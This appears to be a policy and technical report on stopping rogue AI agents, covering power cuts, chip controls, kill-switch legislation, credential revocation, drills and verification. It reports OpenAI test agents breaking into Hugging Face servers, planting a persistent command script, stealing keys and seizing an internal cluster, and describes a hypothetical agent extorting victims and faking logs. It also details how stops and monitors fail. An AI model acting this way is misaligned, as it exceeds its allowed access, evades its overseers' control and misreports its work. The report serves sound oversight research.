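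On July 10, 2024, a failed part on a 230-kilovolt line caused six faults in 82 seconds, none longer than 66 milliseconds, and about 1,500 megawatts of data centre demand left the grid. The data centres' own controls disconnected it, not the utility's equipment. In many cases the control was a counter, which typically moves a site to backup power after three disturbances in a minute and keeps it there until a person reconnects it. About 1,260 megawatts dropped off at the third disturbance and did not return for hours.

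The second event was more than twice as large. At 7:56 am on July 22, 2026, a conductor came loose on a line owned by the utility Dominion. Wharton (2026), in *Dominion Load Transfer Event*, puts the resulting transfer at about 3,800 megawatts, the largest PJM has experienced. PJM runs the grid in all or part of 13 states and Washington, DC. In its preliminary findings, Dominion reported a first loss of 2,970 megawatts and a second of 1,099 about a minute later. The data centres returned to the grid within 30 minutes.

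Both events are strong evidence that data centres can replace thousands of megawatts of grid power within minutes, without waiting for anyone to decide. They don't show how long the sites could have kept running during a deliberate cut, because nobody was trying to shut them down and the operators could return to the grid when they chose.

The 2026 event also shows how a deliberate cut could affect other customers. According to PJM, the first transfer raised the voltage on the grid, which prompted the second group of data centres to disconnect. Cutting off several large sites at once could likewise push their neighbours on to backup power and force grid operators to rebalance supply quickly. PJM did so within nine minutes in July. Responders could reduce the risk by disconnecting one site at a time, but the stop would take longer.

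#### How long the generators last

Cutting a data centre's grid power and blockading its fuel deliveries would probably shut it down eventually, but too slowly to serve as an emergency stop. A diesel generator burns roughly a quarter of a litre per kilowatt-hour, so a 100-megawatt data centre on backup power would need about 25,000 litres an hour. If its tanks held two days' supply, an agent that completes a step every 20 seconds could take 8,640 more steps before the generators ran dry. To keep running after that, the site would need a 30,000-litre tanker about every 70 minutes, and the police could easily turn those away.

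Some new data centres do not depend on the grid. Axios' *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers* (2026) cites a count of 12 projects whose main power supply is on site, with about 10.6 gigawatts of announced capacity. No utility could disconnect them. Officials could try to cut off their gas, but this may not be enough either. In July, an off-grid data centre in Virginia lost its gas turbines for 24 hours and ran on diesel generators.

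#### Who could order it

US law gives officials no quick way to order a power cut to stop a rogue AI agent. The grid rules do not provide for urgently disconnecting an industrial site because its computers are harming people far away, according to Heatmap's *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue* (2026), which describes the Brown University paper. The authorities might eventually get a court order, but the agent could have copied itself by then.

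The closest existing federal authority serves the opposite purpose, keeping the electricity on. Since January 2026, the Department of Energy has issued emergency orders that let grid operators direct large customers to use their own generators when electricity is short (Spotlight PA, 2026). On July 2, the grid operator PJM warned large customers in three areas, including Dominion's, that they might have to be ready to switch to their generators within 15 minutes. According to ReliabilityFirst, a regional reliability organisation, PJM did not order the switch during that heatwave. Combs (2026), in *Emergency order by US to 'prevent blackouts' could affect data centres*, reported another such order in October.

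These orders would take a data centre off the grid but leave its computers running on generators. They show that a grid operator can have contacts at each large site and a procedure with a deadline in minutes. Congress could build on that procedure, but it would need to add a requirement that the generators stay off.

A government may also be reluctant to cut the power. The NAACP, a civil rights organisation, sued over the dozens of gas turbines that power Colossus 2, an AI data centre built by Elon Musk's company xAI. In June 2026, the Justice Department told the court that the lawsuit threatened national, economic and energy security by seeking to shut off that supply, according to MLex's *US DOJ says shutting down xAI's gas turbines in Mississippi threatens national* (2026). The case does not involve a rogue AI, and officials could take a different view in an emergency, but an operator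 resisting a shutdown would probably cite the department's argument.

Operators would have a financial reason to resist a shutdown. Scientific American cites an estimate by the energy-data firm Cleanview that AI data centres can earn $10 million to $12 million a year for each megawatt. At that rate, a mistaken cut would cost a 100-megawatt site about $3 million a day, not counting any losses to its customers.

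#### Finding the right building

Anyone cutting the power must first know which building to cut off. Reliability standards that NERC is drafting may help a little. They would require the owners and operators of a computing site to register if it draws at least 50 megawatts and connects at 100 kilovolts or more. Federal regulators want the first set of standards by December 31, 2026. The standards are meant to protect the grid, but emergency officials could also use the register to find out whom to call.

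It would miss many places where an agent could run. Running a model takes far less computing power than training it, so the possible sites are smaller, more numerous and harder to see, as Colgan and colleagues stress. A server with eight GPUs, enough for one copy of a large model, draws about 10 kilowatts, one five-thousandth of the registration threshold.

### Building the stop into the chip

A control built into the chip would stay with it wherever it went and whoever owned it. It might therefore work against a stolen copy of the weights running on someone else's machines, where every measure discussed so far fails. Most of the proposals come from people concerned with export controls, who want to stop smuggled chips from being useful to China, and their designs suit that purpose better than emergencies.

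#### Location checks

In a location check, a server at a known place sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs with a secret key and returns. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a round trip of five milliseconds or less proves that the chip is within 500 kilometres of the server. The owner can delay the reply but cannot speed it up. A fast reply can therefore confirm that the chip is where it should be, while a slow one needs explaining but does not prove that the chip has moved.

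Much of the technology this requires has already shipped. Nvidia's recent data centre GPUs contain unique keys and can prove to a remote server that they are genuine and running approved firmware. The location service was still a prototype in December 2025, when Reuters reported that Nvidia had built optional software to estimate which country a chip was in, and had demonstrated it privately but not released it. The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would require some form of location verification for advanced chips exported from the United States.

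In an emergency, a location check could help find the right building if the chips respond to the check, but it cannot stop anything.

#### Licences that expire

An expiring licence works like the leases described for fleets, except that the chip enforces it. The manufacturer or a regulator signs a licence for a set period or amount of computation, and when the licence runs out, the chip slows down or stops.

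There are commercial precedents in related products. Nvidia's software for sharing a GPU between virtual machines gets a licence from a server and limits performance without one, and Intel has sold server processors with features that customers unlock by licence. For AI chips, the idea is still a proposal, though designs have been published. Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers set out one version in *Secure, Governable Chips*, a 2024 report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank.

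A 30-day licence is short enough to make a smuggled chip a bad investment, but a dangerous agent could keep running for up to 30 days after the issuer stopped renewing the licence. A licence lasting a few minutes would work as an emergency stop, but a failure at the issuer could then halt every licensed AI chip in the world. Banks and foreign governments are unlikely to accept that risk.

#### Remote disabling

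Remote disabling would let the manufacturer or a government switch off a chip by sending it a signed command. Nvidia, the leading supplier, says its GPUs have no such function, so for its chips this is only a proposal.

David Reber, Nvidia's chief security officer, wrote in August 2025 that the company's GPUs "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors". Chinese regulators had summoned Nvidia days earlier over suspected backdoors in its H20 chip. He argued that a permanent means of disabling hardware would give hackers and hostile states a single point to attack, and would damage trust in American technology. He cited the Clipper chip, a US government encryption device from the 1990s with built-in access for the authorities, in which researchers found serious flaws. Reber distinguished built-in switches from optional, owner-controlled software for monitoring or wiping a device.

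Supporters of chip-level controls reply that the mechanism need not be a backdoor. In the CNAS design, a chip could check a licence without revealing what its owner is computing or giving anyone access to the data. Supporters of location checks add that knowing roughly where a chip is doesn't give anyone the power to turn it off. Chips also already accept firmware updates signed with the manufacturer's key, so a thief with that key might be able to disable a great many of them even without new controls.

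Nvidia has the stronger argument on remote disabling, at least for chips in general use. The company already guards one dangerous secret, its firmware key, but that is a poor reason to create another whose only function is to disable chips. Nvidia's objections are much weaker against location checks. Expiring licences are an intermediate case, because they add no secret command but do add a service whose failure would stop the chips.

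Any of these mechanisms would also take years to have much effect. If the world's stock of AI computing power doubled every year and every chip made from today had the mechanism, older chips would still provide a quarter of the total after two years. An AI agent seeking hardware to run on would need only a tiny part of that. Chips also cannot identify a particular model, so disabling a chip stops any other work running on it.

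### An AI already spread across the world's networks

All these measures work only if responders can identify the building or the chips. In a 2025 paper for RAND, Michael Vermeer examined three options for governments if responders could not do so because an AI had already copied itself across computers around the world.

The first is a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, a burst of energy from a nuclear explosion far above the ground that can damage electronics and power lines over a very large area. Nobody knows how much modern computing equipment would survive, and owners can shield their most important equipment. The pulse would be much more certain to harm people than to destroy the computers, because it would disable the electricity, water and hospitals people rely on. Another nuclear power might also mistake the explosion for an attack.

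The second is to shut down the global internet. Governments could try to have networks withdraw their BGP routes, disable the system that translates website names into addresses, or physically disconnect cables and exchanges. The internet consists of more than 70,000 separately run networks, and no authority can command them all. Disabling the naming system would not stop a program that had stored the numerical addresses it needed. Even a complete shutdown would only isolate the copies from one another, and each could keep running and resume contact when the internet returned. The shutdown would also cut off communications for the people trying to coordinate the response.

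The third option is to release other software against the rogue AI. Vermeer describes "digital vermin", simple programs that would spread through networks and compete with it for computing power, and a more capable hunter-killer AI that would find and destroy it. Unlike the other two options, this one could in principle be selective. But someone would have to build and test the software beforehand, and a program able to break into computers everywhere and defeat a rogue AI could itself go rogue.

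Vermeer concludes that existing tools may well fail against an AI that has spread this far, and that the most drastic ones would do enormous damage. His analysis is speculative, since nobody has tried any of these measures at scale, but the conclusion seems right because it rests mostly on well-understood facts about how the internet and the power grid work. Much depends on the hardware the AI needs, since one that required large clusters of specialised chips would be more vulnerable than one that could run on ordinary computers.

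### When a blunt measure is worth using

Physical measures add most when an agent has defeated the host's controls but the operator is willing to help. Staff can unplug the network cables and open the breaker behind the UPS, and the agent can't stop them with any password or kernel it has captured. If the agent's servers have their own racks and circuits, staff may not have to shut down the whole building. A company that runs dangerous evaluations could arrange this in advance quite cheaply. It would need a short list of the cables and breakers, and somebody on site at all hours with permission to disconnect them.

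If the operator refuses, stopping the system is harder but may still be possible, as long as it is in one known place. Disconnecting the network first would limit the harm to outsiders while officials went to court or blocked fuel deliveries to the backup generators. Cutting grid power alone would achieve little, because it would warn the operator, and perhaps the agent, without stopping either.

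These measures add nothing when the host's controls still work and the operator is using them. Pausing a virtual machine is faster than reaching a breaker, preserves the machine's memory and doesn't interrupt other users' work. The measures also add little against an agent that already has copies elsewhere. Cutting the power to one copy erases its memory, which might be the best evidence of where the others are, so responders would do better to isolate and examine that machine before switching it off.

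## Where stop policies and technical enforcement fail to meet

The AI Kill Switch Act would require large AI companies to be able to stop inference, cut off user access, suspend an account or a pattern of use, and shut a system down. A company that hosts its own model already has most of the mechanisms it would need. The table matches each duty to a mechanism, the party that controls it, and the evidence that the mechanism worked.

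| Duty | Mechanism | Intervention owner | Evidence that it worked | No mechanism for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop inference | Kill or freeze every model server, and keep the control plane from replacing them | Whoever administers the hosts: the developer or a cloud company | Every host reports an empty or frozen control group | Copies on hosts that are missing from the list or that somebody else runs |
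| End user access | Refuse all requests at the gateway and revoke access keys | Developer, and any company that resells access | Test requests fail through every sales channel | Users who hold their own copy of the weights |
| Suspend an account, user or use pattern | Block the account's keys; for a pattern, a classifier that recognises the behaviour | Developer or reseller | The account's requests fail; for a pattern, only an estimate | People who open new accounts, and behaviour the classifier misses |
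| Shut down | Depends on what the term means | Developer, cloud companies, perhaps customers | No agreed test | Whatever agents have already started elsewhere |

Use patterns are the hardest to verify. Suppose that 10,000 of a provider's 10 million accounts are using a model in some dangerous way, and the classifier catches 95% of them. The other 500 continue, and they don't appear in the provider's log of blocked requests, which contains only what the classifier caught. If staff or a government auditor checked 10,000 of the remaining accounts at random, they would have about a 60% chance of finding none of the 500.

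The bill does not define "shut down". Courts usually assume that each item in a list adds something, so the term probably means more than stopping inference and ending access, which the bill lists separately. The House text counts software that operates autonomously by using AI as an AI system, which suggests that a shutdown includes any agent harnesses the company hosts. Whether it also includes programs those agents have started on other people's machines is much less clear. SB 1047, which California's governor vetoed in 2024, did limit the duty to copies the developer controlled. CISA could adopt a similar limit in its rules, but then no one would be responsible for shutting down the programs outside it.

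### Dangerous incidents during tests

The AI Kill Switch Act excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test of an unreleased model. TechRepublic's *Congress Moves on AI Kill Switch After OpenAI Security Incident* and Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models* both conclude that this breach, which prompted the bill, might therefore not justify an order under it.

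The Secretary of Homeland Security could counter that the incident was not red-teaming, which the bill defines as testing in a controlled environment that simulates real-world conditions. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, which OpenAI did not control and which were not a simulation. But the bill does not define "other structured testing", and the evaluation was a structured test in any ordinary sense. A court might accept either reading. CISA probably could not settle the question by rule, because its duty to update definitions does not extend to covered incidents.

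There is good reason for some exemption, because a test for concealment is meant to find out whether a model will conceal things. Without an exemption, a company that ran 10,000 such tests and found concealment in 1% of them would owe the government 100 incident reports, while a competitor that ran no tests would owe none.

The bill may also cover only systems offered to third parties, as Broadband Breakfast reads it. If so, a company could use an unreleased model internally for months without being required to have a way to stop it.

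Congress could narrow the exemption so that it ends when a model's activity leaves the environment the developer specified before the test. The exemption would then not apply to the agents' unauthorised internet access on July 8 or their takeover of OpenAI's own research cluster on July 19. A rule limited to outside victims would miss the takeover.

However, the developer would still have to notice that the activity had left the environment. OpenAI connected its agents to the intrusion only after the intrusion had ended, so a broader definition would not have produced an order in time. The change would also reward developers for specifying the environment loosely. If a company listed its whole research network as the environment, very little would count as leaving it. An outside evaluator could review these boundaries, but that would add a step before every dangerous test.

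### Weights on other firms' machines

In an example from Colgan and colleagues, a developer has no way to stop an agent built on its model. A mid-sized firm licenses the model's closed weights, fine-tunes the model for commercial cyber operations, and runs the resulting agent on leased capacity in a colocation data centre. The licence restricts what the firm may build and sell, but gives the developer no control over the agent or the hardware it runs on.

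Over several weeks, the agent gains unauthorised access to a few hundred organisations, including utilities and hospital systems. It begins to extract payments disguised as consulting fees. It creates more credentials under the firm's verified billing relationship, so nobody has a complete list of its access, and it gives the firm false logs.

If the AI Kill Switch Act were in force, the Secretary would have trouble finding anyone to order:

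- The developer probably meets the bill's revenue test, but it has no means of stopping the agent. It could cancel the licence, which would make the firm's use unlawful without ending it.
- The firm administers the hosts and could kill the agent's processes within seconds. But a mid-sized firm is unlikely to have earned $500 million from the model in a year, so the bill would probably not apply to it.
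- The colocation operator could disconnect the firm's cables or power. It does not operate an AI system, so the bill would not apply to it either.

Open weights, which anyone can download, make the problem worse. A developer can take the file off its website but cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded. The bill covers companies that offer a model "through a programmatic interface, hosted service, or other similar mechanism", and a file download may not qualify. The bill's cost test applies to the model regardless of who trained it, so a cloud company that earned $500 million from hosting somebody else's open model would have duties, while hundreds of smaller companies hosting the same model would have none.

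The bill requires the Secretary to consider how companies make weights available when updating its definitions, so CISA might be able to extend them to cover developers of open models. But those developers would then have to stop copies on computers they can't access.

*The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) proposes a duty to maintain the capacity to stop at each site where someone could halt an agentic system, and emergency authority for officials to order interruptions at the infrastructure layer. In the Brown University example, the firm would have to keep a working stop for its hosts, and an official could order the colocation operator to disconnect them.

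Perez supports the proposal with about 1,400 incidents of AI harm, which two language models from different laboratories coded independently under a protocol fixed in advance. Roughly 80% of the 1,213 incidents that Perez retained had no stop. Where a stop was possible but absent, the missing element for agentic systems was mostly the technical capacity to stop them. This is useful evidence that new legal powers alone would not be enough. But recorded incidents are not a random sample, and the language models' judgments about whether anyone could have stopped an incident are guesses based on an account of it, so the direction of the result is more trustworthy than the exact percentages.

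A duty to maintain an emergency mechanism at every site would be hard to apply to small hosts. If Congress exempted them, a dangerous agent could run on one, but covering them would require thousands of small companies to maintain a mechanism they might never use. A colocation operator normally knows how much electricity a customer uses but not which model the customer is running, so somebody would have to tell the operator which racks to disconnect. Neither the duty nor the emergency authority would help with a server in a country that refused to cooperate.

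Developers could reduce the problem by writing licences that require each customer's hosts to renew a short lease with the developer, and then refusing renewal in an emergency. This would work against a careless customer, but a determined one could remove the check using administrator rights on the hosts. Customers who choose private deployment to avoid depending on the developer's servers would probably also resist such a condition.

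### What a stopped process leaves behind

Even if an operator kills every process an agent was running, some of its work may continue. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, give an example in which two customers, A and B, have each authorised the same remote worker, a program on another company's system. Before A orders a stop, A's agent makes a reservation and puts a message in a queue telling the worker to complete it. A's operator then receives three reassuring signals:

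- The remote service acknowledges the cancellation. This shows only that it accepted the request or tried to cancel the task.
- The agent's process exits. This shows that one process on one host has ended.
- The authorisation server revokes the agent's token. This shows that the server no longer accepts that token, but other credentials derived from it may still work.

The worker can still complete the reservation after the stop because the queue accepted the message beforehand. The operator cannot simply kill the worker, because B still has a right to use the worker.

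On July 11, one of OpenAI's agents installed a control script on Hugging Face's servers. Every five seconds, the script fetched a file of commands from a public dataset and ran any new ones. Even if OpenAI had shut down all of its agents that evening, the script would have kept checking for commands until somebody at Hugging Face removed it.

On July 13, agents stole a key that could sign administrator credentials for a software store inside OpenAI. Six days later, agents running a different internal model found the stolen key material and the code for forging credentials in a part of the store that anyone on the network could read without logging in. They used both to regain administrator access. Ending the earlier runs would not have prevented this, because the later agents needed only the files.

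OpenAI's responders began ending the active runs on July 19, but they still had cleanup to do. Early the next day, they ended six groups of programs that the models had created, disabled 311 storage areas that agents had used to exchange messages, and removed 22 administrator accounts. One of those accounts still existed more than seven hours after responders began ending the runs.

#### Revoking everything the agent was given

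Operators can find such leftovers by recording, from the start, what each agent receives and creates. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) recommends registering every agent with its owner, its permitted tools and whether it may create sub-agents to carry out parts of its task. Narrow, short-lived credentials would limit how long a forgotten credential could work. Each agent's record would stay on file after the agent is retired so that investigators could consult it.

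*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes linking an agent's credentials to those of its sub-agents, so that revoking the agent's credentials would invalidate all credentials derived from them. The operator would then not need to find and stop each sub-agent separately.

Revoking an agent's credentials would not invalidate those it found by itself. On July 10, one of OpenAI's agents found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset and shared them with the other agents. OpenAI had never issued these credentials, so it could not revoke them. MuleSoft's Agent Kill Switch probably has a similar limit. According to Axios, the product blocks the credentials an agent needs, and the company says the kill order holds "even if the agent tries to evade it". That claim is plausible for credentials the product manages, but the product can hardly block a password that the agent found elsewhere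 and can use without going through it.

#### Refusing late actions

Zhu and Wang propose a protocol that deals with the queued message directly. It has four main steps:

1. A central ledger marks A's permission as withdrawn, so that nobody can issue new credentials under it.
2. Every service that could carry out an action for A's agent installs a "fence", a rule that refuses anything relying on the old permission.
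3. Each service accounts for the work it accepted before its fence was in place, including messages in transit to other services.
4. A verifier checks the reports and declares the task quiescent (unable to cause further protected actions), not quiescent, or indeterminate.

In the example, the worker would refuse A's message but keep working for B. If the worker's service did not reply, the result would be indeterminate, however long the operator waited. Without this rule, a responder under pressure might treat the lack of a reply as success.

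Zhu and Wang compared several kinds of stop in a suite of 17 test cases. Late actions still went through in two runs that used only cancellation and in one that withdrew the permission without installing fences. Late actions failed in the two runs that withdrew the permission and installed fences. All 17 cases had the expected outcome. The tests support the logic of the protocol, but they involved no real service providers and cannot show how often it would work in practice.

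The main obstacle is getting outside services to support the protocol. If an agent uses 20 services and each has an independent 90% chance of supporting it, the chance that all of them do is about 12%. If any service cannot provide reliable evidence, the result is indeterminate. Even a successful result does not undo actions completed before the fences were in place. Operators could restrict dangerous agents to services that support the protocol, but this would make the agents less useful.

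### A five-second stop in a fourteen-hour response

Suppose an agent begins attacking outside computers and its developer does not stop it voluntarily. In this illustration, monitoring takes 10 minutes to detect the attack, and officials spend two hours deciding to seek an order. Consultation between government departments takes another 12 hours. The order then takes one minute to reach the hosts, which kill the agent in five seconds.

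| Stage | Time | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | 10 minutes | 1.2% |
| Decide | 2 hours | 14.1% |
| Consult officials | 12 hours | 84.6% |
| Deliver the order | 1 minute | 0.1% |
| Kill the processes | 5 seconds | 0.01% |
| Total | 14 hours, 11 minutes and 5 seconds | 100% |

The host accounts for 5 of the 51,065 seconds needed to stop the agent, or about 0.01%. An agent that completes a step every 20 seconds would take about 2,550 steps in that time. Making the kill instantaneous would reduce that number by a quarter of one step, while shortening the officials' consultation from 12 hours to one would reduce it by 1,980 steps.

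The 12-hour figure could easily be wrong. The AI Kill Switch Act sets no minimum time for the Secretary to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The three could confer by telephone in minutes, and they could start while the developer was still investigating. Even with no consultation, though, the response would take more than two hours, and the host's share would still be less than 0.1%. On July 19, OpenAI took five and a half hours even though it needed no one's permission.

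#### Deciding in advance

The obvious remedy is for a company or government to authorise the stop in advance by writing down which evidence justifies which action. Whoever was on duty would then only have to confirm that the evidence existed. If that confirmation were automatic, the response in the example would take 11 minutes and 5 seconds, and the agent would take about 33 steps instead of 2,550. Detection would then account for 90% of the delay, so better monitoring would help much more than stopping the agent faster once it was detected.

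Some fast controls already depend on advance authorisation. *Law at the Speed of AI* describes Nvidia Sentry, a hardware design that monitors agents from a part of the system separate from the host. Nvidia says that when an agent tries to leave its permitted boundary, Sentry can quarantine it within milliseconds. That speed is useful only because somebody set the boundary and chose the response in advance, so the hardware doesn't have to wait for an official's approval.

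The same paper proposes that the parties to a contract agree on remedies and notice periods in advance. If a full stop would cause large losses, the contract could provide for narrowing the agent's permissions instead. In the Brown University example, the lease could allow the colocation operator to disconnect the firm's servers on notice from a named government office, so nobody would have to negotiate during the attack. But the agreement would bind only those who signed it, and a firm could avoid such a clause by renting from another operator.

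The government may find it harder to decide in advance. The House bill requires the Secretary to determine, "in consultation with" the other two officials, that an incident has occurred. The three officials could agree beforehand on what kinds of evidence would suffice, but a company might argue in court that a standing agreement was not consultation about the particular incident. Congress could avoid this dispute by expressly allowing a short-term order before consultation.

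Advance authorisation also makes false alarms more harmful, because nobody has time to catch them. An attacker who knew the rule might imitate the warning signs to shut down a healthy service.

These risks are acceptable for actions that are narrow and easy to reverse, such as an automatic freeze of one group of agents. In the example, the officials could still deliberate for 14 hours, but the agents would be frozen in the meantime. A false alarm would stop that group's work for 14 hours, which would be too long for a system that runs hospital equipment.

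### A working switch with no rules

The opposite problem is a good stop capability with no policy on who may use it. Suppose a company's engineers can freeze 10,000 hosts with one command, but the company has not said who may use that command. An engineer who sees an alarm at night may wait for a manager for fear of being blamed for an outage. Another might freeze the whole fleet because of a fault in one agent. Better host controls would not prevent either mistake, and would make the second one worse.

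Perez also found this kind of gap in incidents involving informational, economic and societal harms, where the element missing from a possible stop was mostly legal or institutional. Stronger host controls would therefore not have been enough in many of those incidents.

Permission to use a switch does not ensure that anyone will use it. Perez describes an accident in February 2026 in which a man fell at the bottom of an escalator in a Massachusetts transit station and his shirt tightened around his throat. Anyone present could have pressed the marked stop button beside him, but riders passed him for more than 20 minutes before a transit employee stopped the escalator. He died ten days later. An AI company's on-call staff are trained and paid to respond, so they should do better than passers-by, but a policy that only permits them to stop a system could have a similar weakness.

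Governments can also have the power to stop AI systems without clear rules for using it. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarises Rozenshtein's argument that the June order against Anthropic showed the government has enormous power over frontier AI but no coherent legal framework for using it. Perez surveyed 40 AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam and found only seven with binding requirements on stopping. None fully specified how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve and when to restart.

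An unclear policy is also a security problem. An opinion article in CyberScoop argues that if Congress required kill switches, it would signal to attackers that American AI agents are weak by design. The article compares the switches to the Clipper chip but concedes that the analogy is limited because the chip exposed private messages. The House bill would leave the switch with the company and give the government no direct access. Even so, if hundreds of employees can stop the whole fleet, an attacker could stop it by compromising any one of their accounts.

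The remedy is to assign each stop to particular people before anyone needs it. A stop policy could cover the four parts of Perez's theory of stopping: what can be interrupted, who may interrupt it, what evidence justifies doing so and whose knowledge counts. A company could turn these into a short list of rules. For example, any on-call engineer must freeze a group of agents within five minutes of a confirmed alarm, and two senior staff must approve a fleet-wide stop. The company would also promise not to punish anyone for an honest mistake.

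A policy like this costs little, but the company can give orders only to its own staff, so it would still need agreements with its cloud providers and customers. Precise rules may also make people less willing to act when the evidence is worrying but fits none of the listed cases. The policy should therefore let staff freeze a small group of agents on suspicion alone, even though this will sometimes interrupt harmless work.

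## Testing a stop, falling back and restarting

An emergency stop can fail without anyone noticing, because nobody uses it until there is an emergency. An expired credential or a renamed group of hosts can disable it while everything else keeps working. In December 2024, a new service for collecting operating data overwhelmed OpenAI's control plane, and the company's products were down or badly degraded for four hours and 22 minutes, according to OpenAI's *API, ChatGPT & Sora Facing Issues*. Nobody was attacking the control plane, but a stop order that relied on it might not have got through during the outage.

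Few organisations seem to have checked how quickly they can halt an AI system. In 2026, the professional association ISACA polled more than 3,400 people who work in security, audit and similar fields, and 56% did not know how quickly they could do this in a security incident, according to BriefGlance's *AI Security Lags*.

### How often an untested stop would fail

Engineers who design shutdown valves for chemical plants have the same problem. IEC 61508, the international standard on the functional safety of electronic systems, uses a measure called the average probability of failure on demand. It is the chance that a safety function won't work when somebody needs it. Britain's workplace-safety regulator gives a simple approximation in HSE's *Appendix 3 Partial Proof Testing Example*:

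average probability of failure on demand ≈ λT/2

Here λ is the rate of hidden failures and T is the time between tests. The chance that a hidden failure occurs between two tests is about λT. The failure is about equally likely to occur at any point in the interval, so on average it goes unnoticed for half the interval, which is why the formula divides by two.

Suppose a stop mechanism develops a hidden failure once every 100,000 hours, or about every 11 years. Then λ is 0.00001 per hour, and the results are:

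- With yearly tests: 0.00001 × 8,760 / 2 ≈ 0.044, or 4.4%
- With monthly tests: 0.00001 × 730 / 2 ≈ 0.004, or 0.4%

IEC 61508 ranks safety functions in four levels by how likely they are to fail when needed. On this measure alone, monthly tests would raise the mechanism from the lowest level (a 1% to 10% chance of failure) to the next (0.1% to 1%) without new equipment. The approximation holds only if engineers repair faults quickly and real emergencies are rare, at most about one a year.

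The test also has to cover the whole mechanism. In an HSE example, operators fully test a valve every four years, and its average probability of failure is 3.2%. Also testing some of its parts every three months reduces this to 1.5%. Even hourly tests of those parts could not bring it below 1.4%, because the other parts would still account for nearly all the risk. An AI company would have the same problem if it sent a test message to every host each day but killed a real process only once a year. It would have very little evidence that its stop orders work, despite good evidence that they arrive.

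#### Software faults and hostile agents

The formula suits hardware, which wears out and which engineers repair after a failed test. A software error is a design mistake, so it is present from the first day. *Qualitative Considerations on PFDavg and Bernoulli-pfd* treats the chance that such an error makes any one use fail as constant, regardless of how many uses came before. Daily tests of familiar cases would not have found the bug behind Cloudflare's kill-switch outage, because it appeared only with a type of rule that nobody had tried.

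A short run of successful tests is also weak evidence that a stop will work reliably. If every order has the same independent chance of failing, 12 successes in a row show with 95% confidence only that this chance is below about 22%. It takes about 300 successes in a row to show that it is below 1%, and the test orders have to resemble real ones. Software updates can introduce new errors, so a developer that updates its hosts weekly should test the stop after every update.

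The formula is close to useless against a hostile agent because the failures are no longer random. The agent could disable the stop an hour after a successful test and act the same day. Axios reported that researchers don't yet know whether people can stop a system designed to evade them. A company would learn more by paying a skilled team to attack the stop mechanism than by adding routine tests.

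### What a useful drill looks like

A good drill uses live hosts, because a test environment usually lacks the real fleet's forgotten machines and outdated software. It doesn't need all of them. If 1% of a company's 10,000 hosts would fail to carry out a stop order, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one. Freezing the processes on the sampled hosts does the least harm, but some drills should kill them, since only a kill tests whether the control plane replaces them. If each model server took four minutes to reload, killing all 300 would lose 20 host-hours of work.

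The on-call staff should not know when the drill will happen, because otherwise the drill measures how fast people act when they are already at their keyboards. One person who knows about the drill should be ready to call it off if a real problem occurs. Timing starts when the simulated alarm sounds, so that the result includes the time people take to decide, and stops when the last process has ended. The average time per host would be misleading, because if 299 hosts stopped in five seconds and one ran for six hours, the average would be only 77 seconds.

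Someone outside the response team should count the agents still running after the stop, using records that do not come from the control plane that sent the order. Before the test, this person could also hide a few harmless test agents, such as one on a host missing from the inventory and one that has scheduled its own restart on its host. The responders pass if they find all the hidden agents.

A team that expects punishment for a bad drill result has a reason to choose hosts that are easy to stop. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) recommends blameless reviews after emergencies because they encourage the people closest to an incident to be honest. Such reviews would suit drills too. The paper also recommends regular tabletop simulations, in which participants talk through an imaginary crisis.

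### The exercises published so far

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed public account of such an exercise. RAND ran the same two-hour tabletop exercise four times, starting in spring 2025. A total of 50 participants, including current and former US officials, played senior members of the National Security Council.

In the first half, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots and infrastructure killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was responsible. In the second half, set a week later, the players learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack and were spreading around the world.

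In all four runs, players wanted to shut down the infected systems but thought the government's ability to do so was poor. They did not know which systems were most at risk, whether a coordinated shutdown was possible or what else it would disrupt. They wanted a plan for finding, tracking and shutting down compromised systems, and indicated that the United States had not prepared one. Their preferred response depended heavily on who was to blame. They would have confronted China if it had launched the attack, but sought its help against a rogue AI.

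These are informed opinions about a fictional crisis, and the systems involved were mostly robots and infrastructure controls, not model servers. The exercise is good evidence that officials would start without a plan, but not of how long a stop would take. *Responding to the Unknown* describes a similar simulation that the Institute for Security and Technology led in Washington, built around ambiguous intelligence about a potential loss of control.

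Some companies say they have tested their emergency procedures on live systems. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, the Chinese developer Z.ai reported at least one full live emergency drill in the previous 12 months. It also said it had tested its ability to return to an earlier model worldwide within 12 hours, and that it had a named incident commander and a round-the-clock duty roster. OpenAI cited its withdrawal of a GPT-4o update that had made the model too flattering.

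None of these accounts includes a measured time to stop. Z.ai's 12 hours is a self-reported upper limit, and an agent that completes a step every 20 seconds could take 2,160 steps in that time. The best public timings still come from real events, such as the withdrawal of Fable 5 in June 2026.

### How an outsider could verify a stop

The audit in the AI Kill Switch Act could use telemetry or an on-site inspection. Hardware attestation is a third possibility.

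Telemetry is the fastest way to check a stop. A verifier could watch requests served, GPU load and network traffic fall to zero within minutes. But these figures come from the company's own systems, and a compromised host or a dishonest operator could falsify them. Electricity meter readings are harder to falsify but less precise. If a data centre runs 1,000 servers that draw 10 kilowatts each, an unexplained variation of 1% in its total load is enough to power ten of them. Meter readings can show that most of a large fleet has stopped, but a verifier relying on them could easily miss one copy that is still running.

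Inspectors can examine the machines directly, copy their disks and question the staff. But they can only visit the sites they know about, and an operator could restart a machine after they leave. They also have many hosts to check. If ten of 10,000 hosts survive a stop, the sample of 300 that works well in a drill has only about a 26% chance of including any of them.

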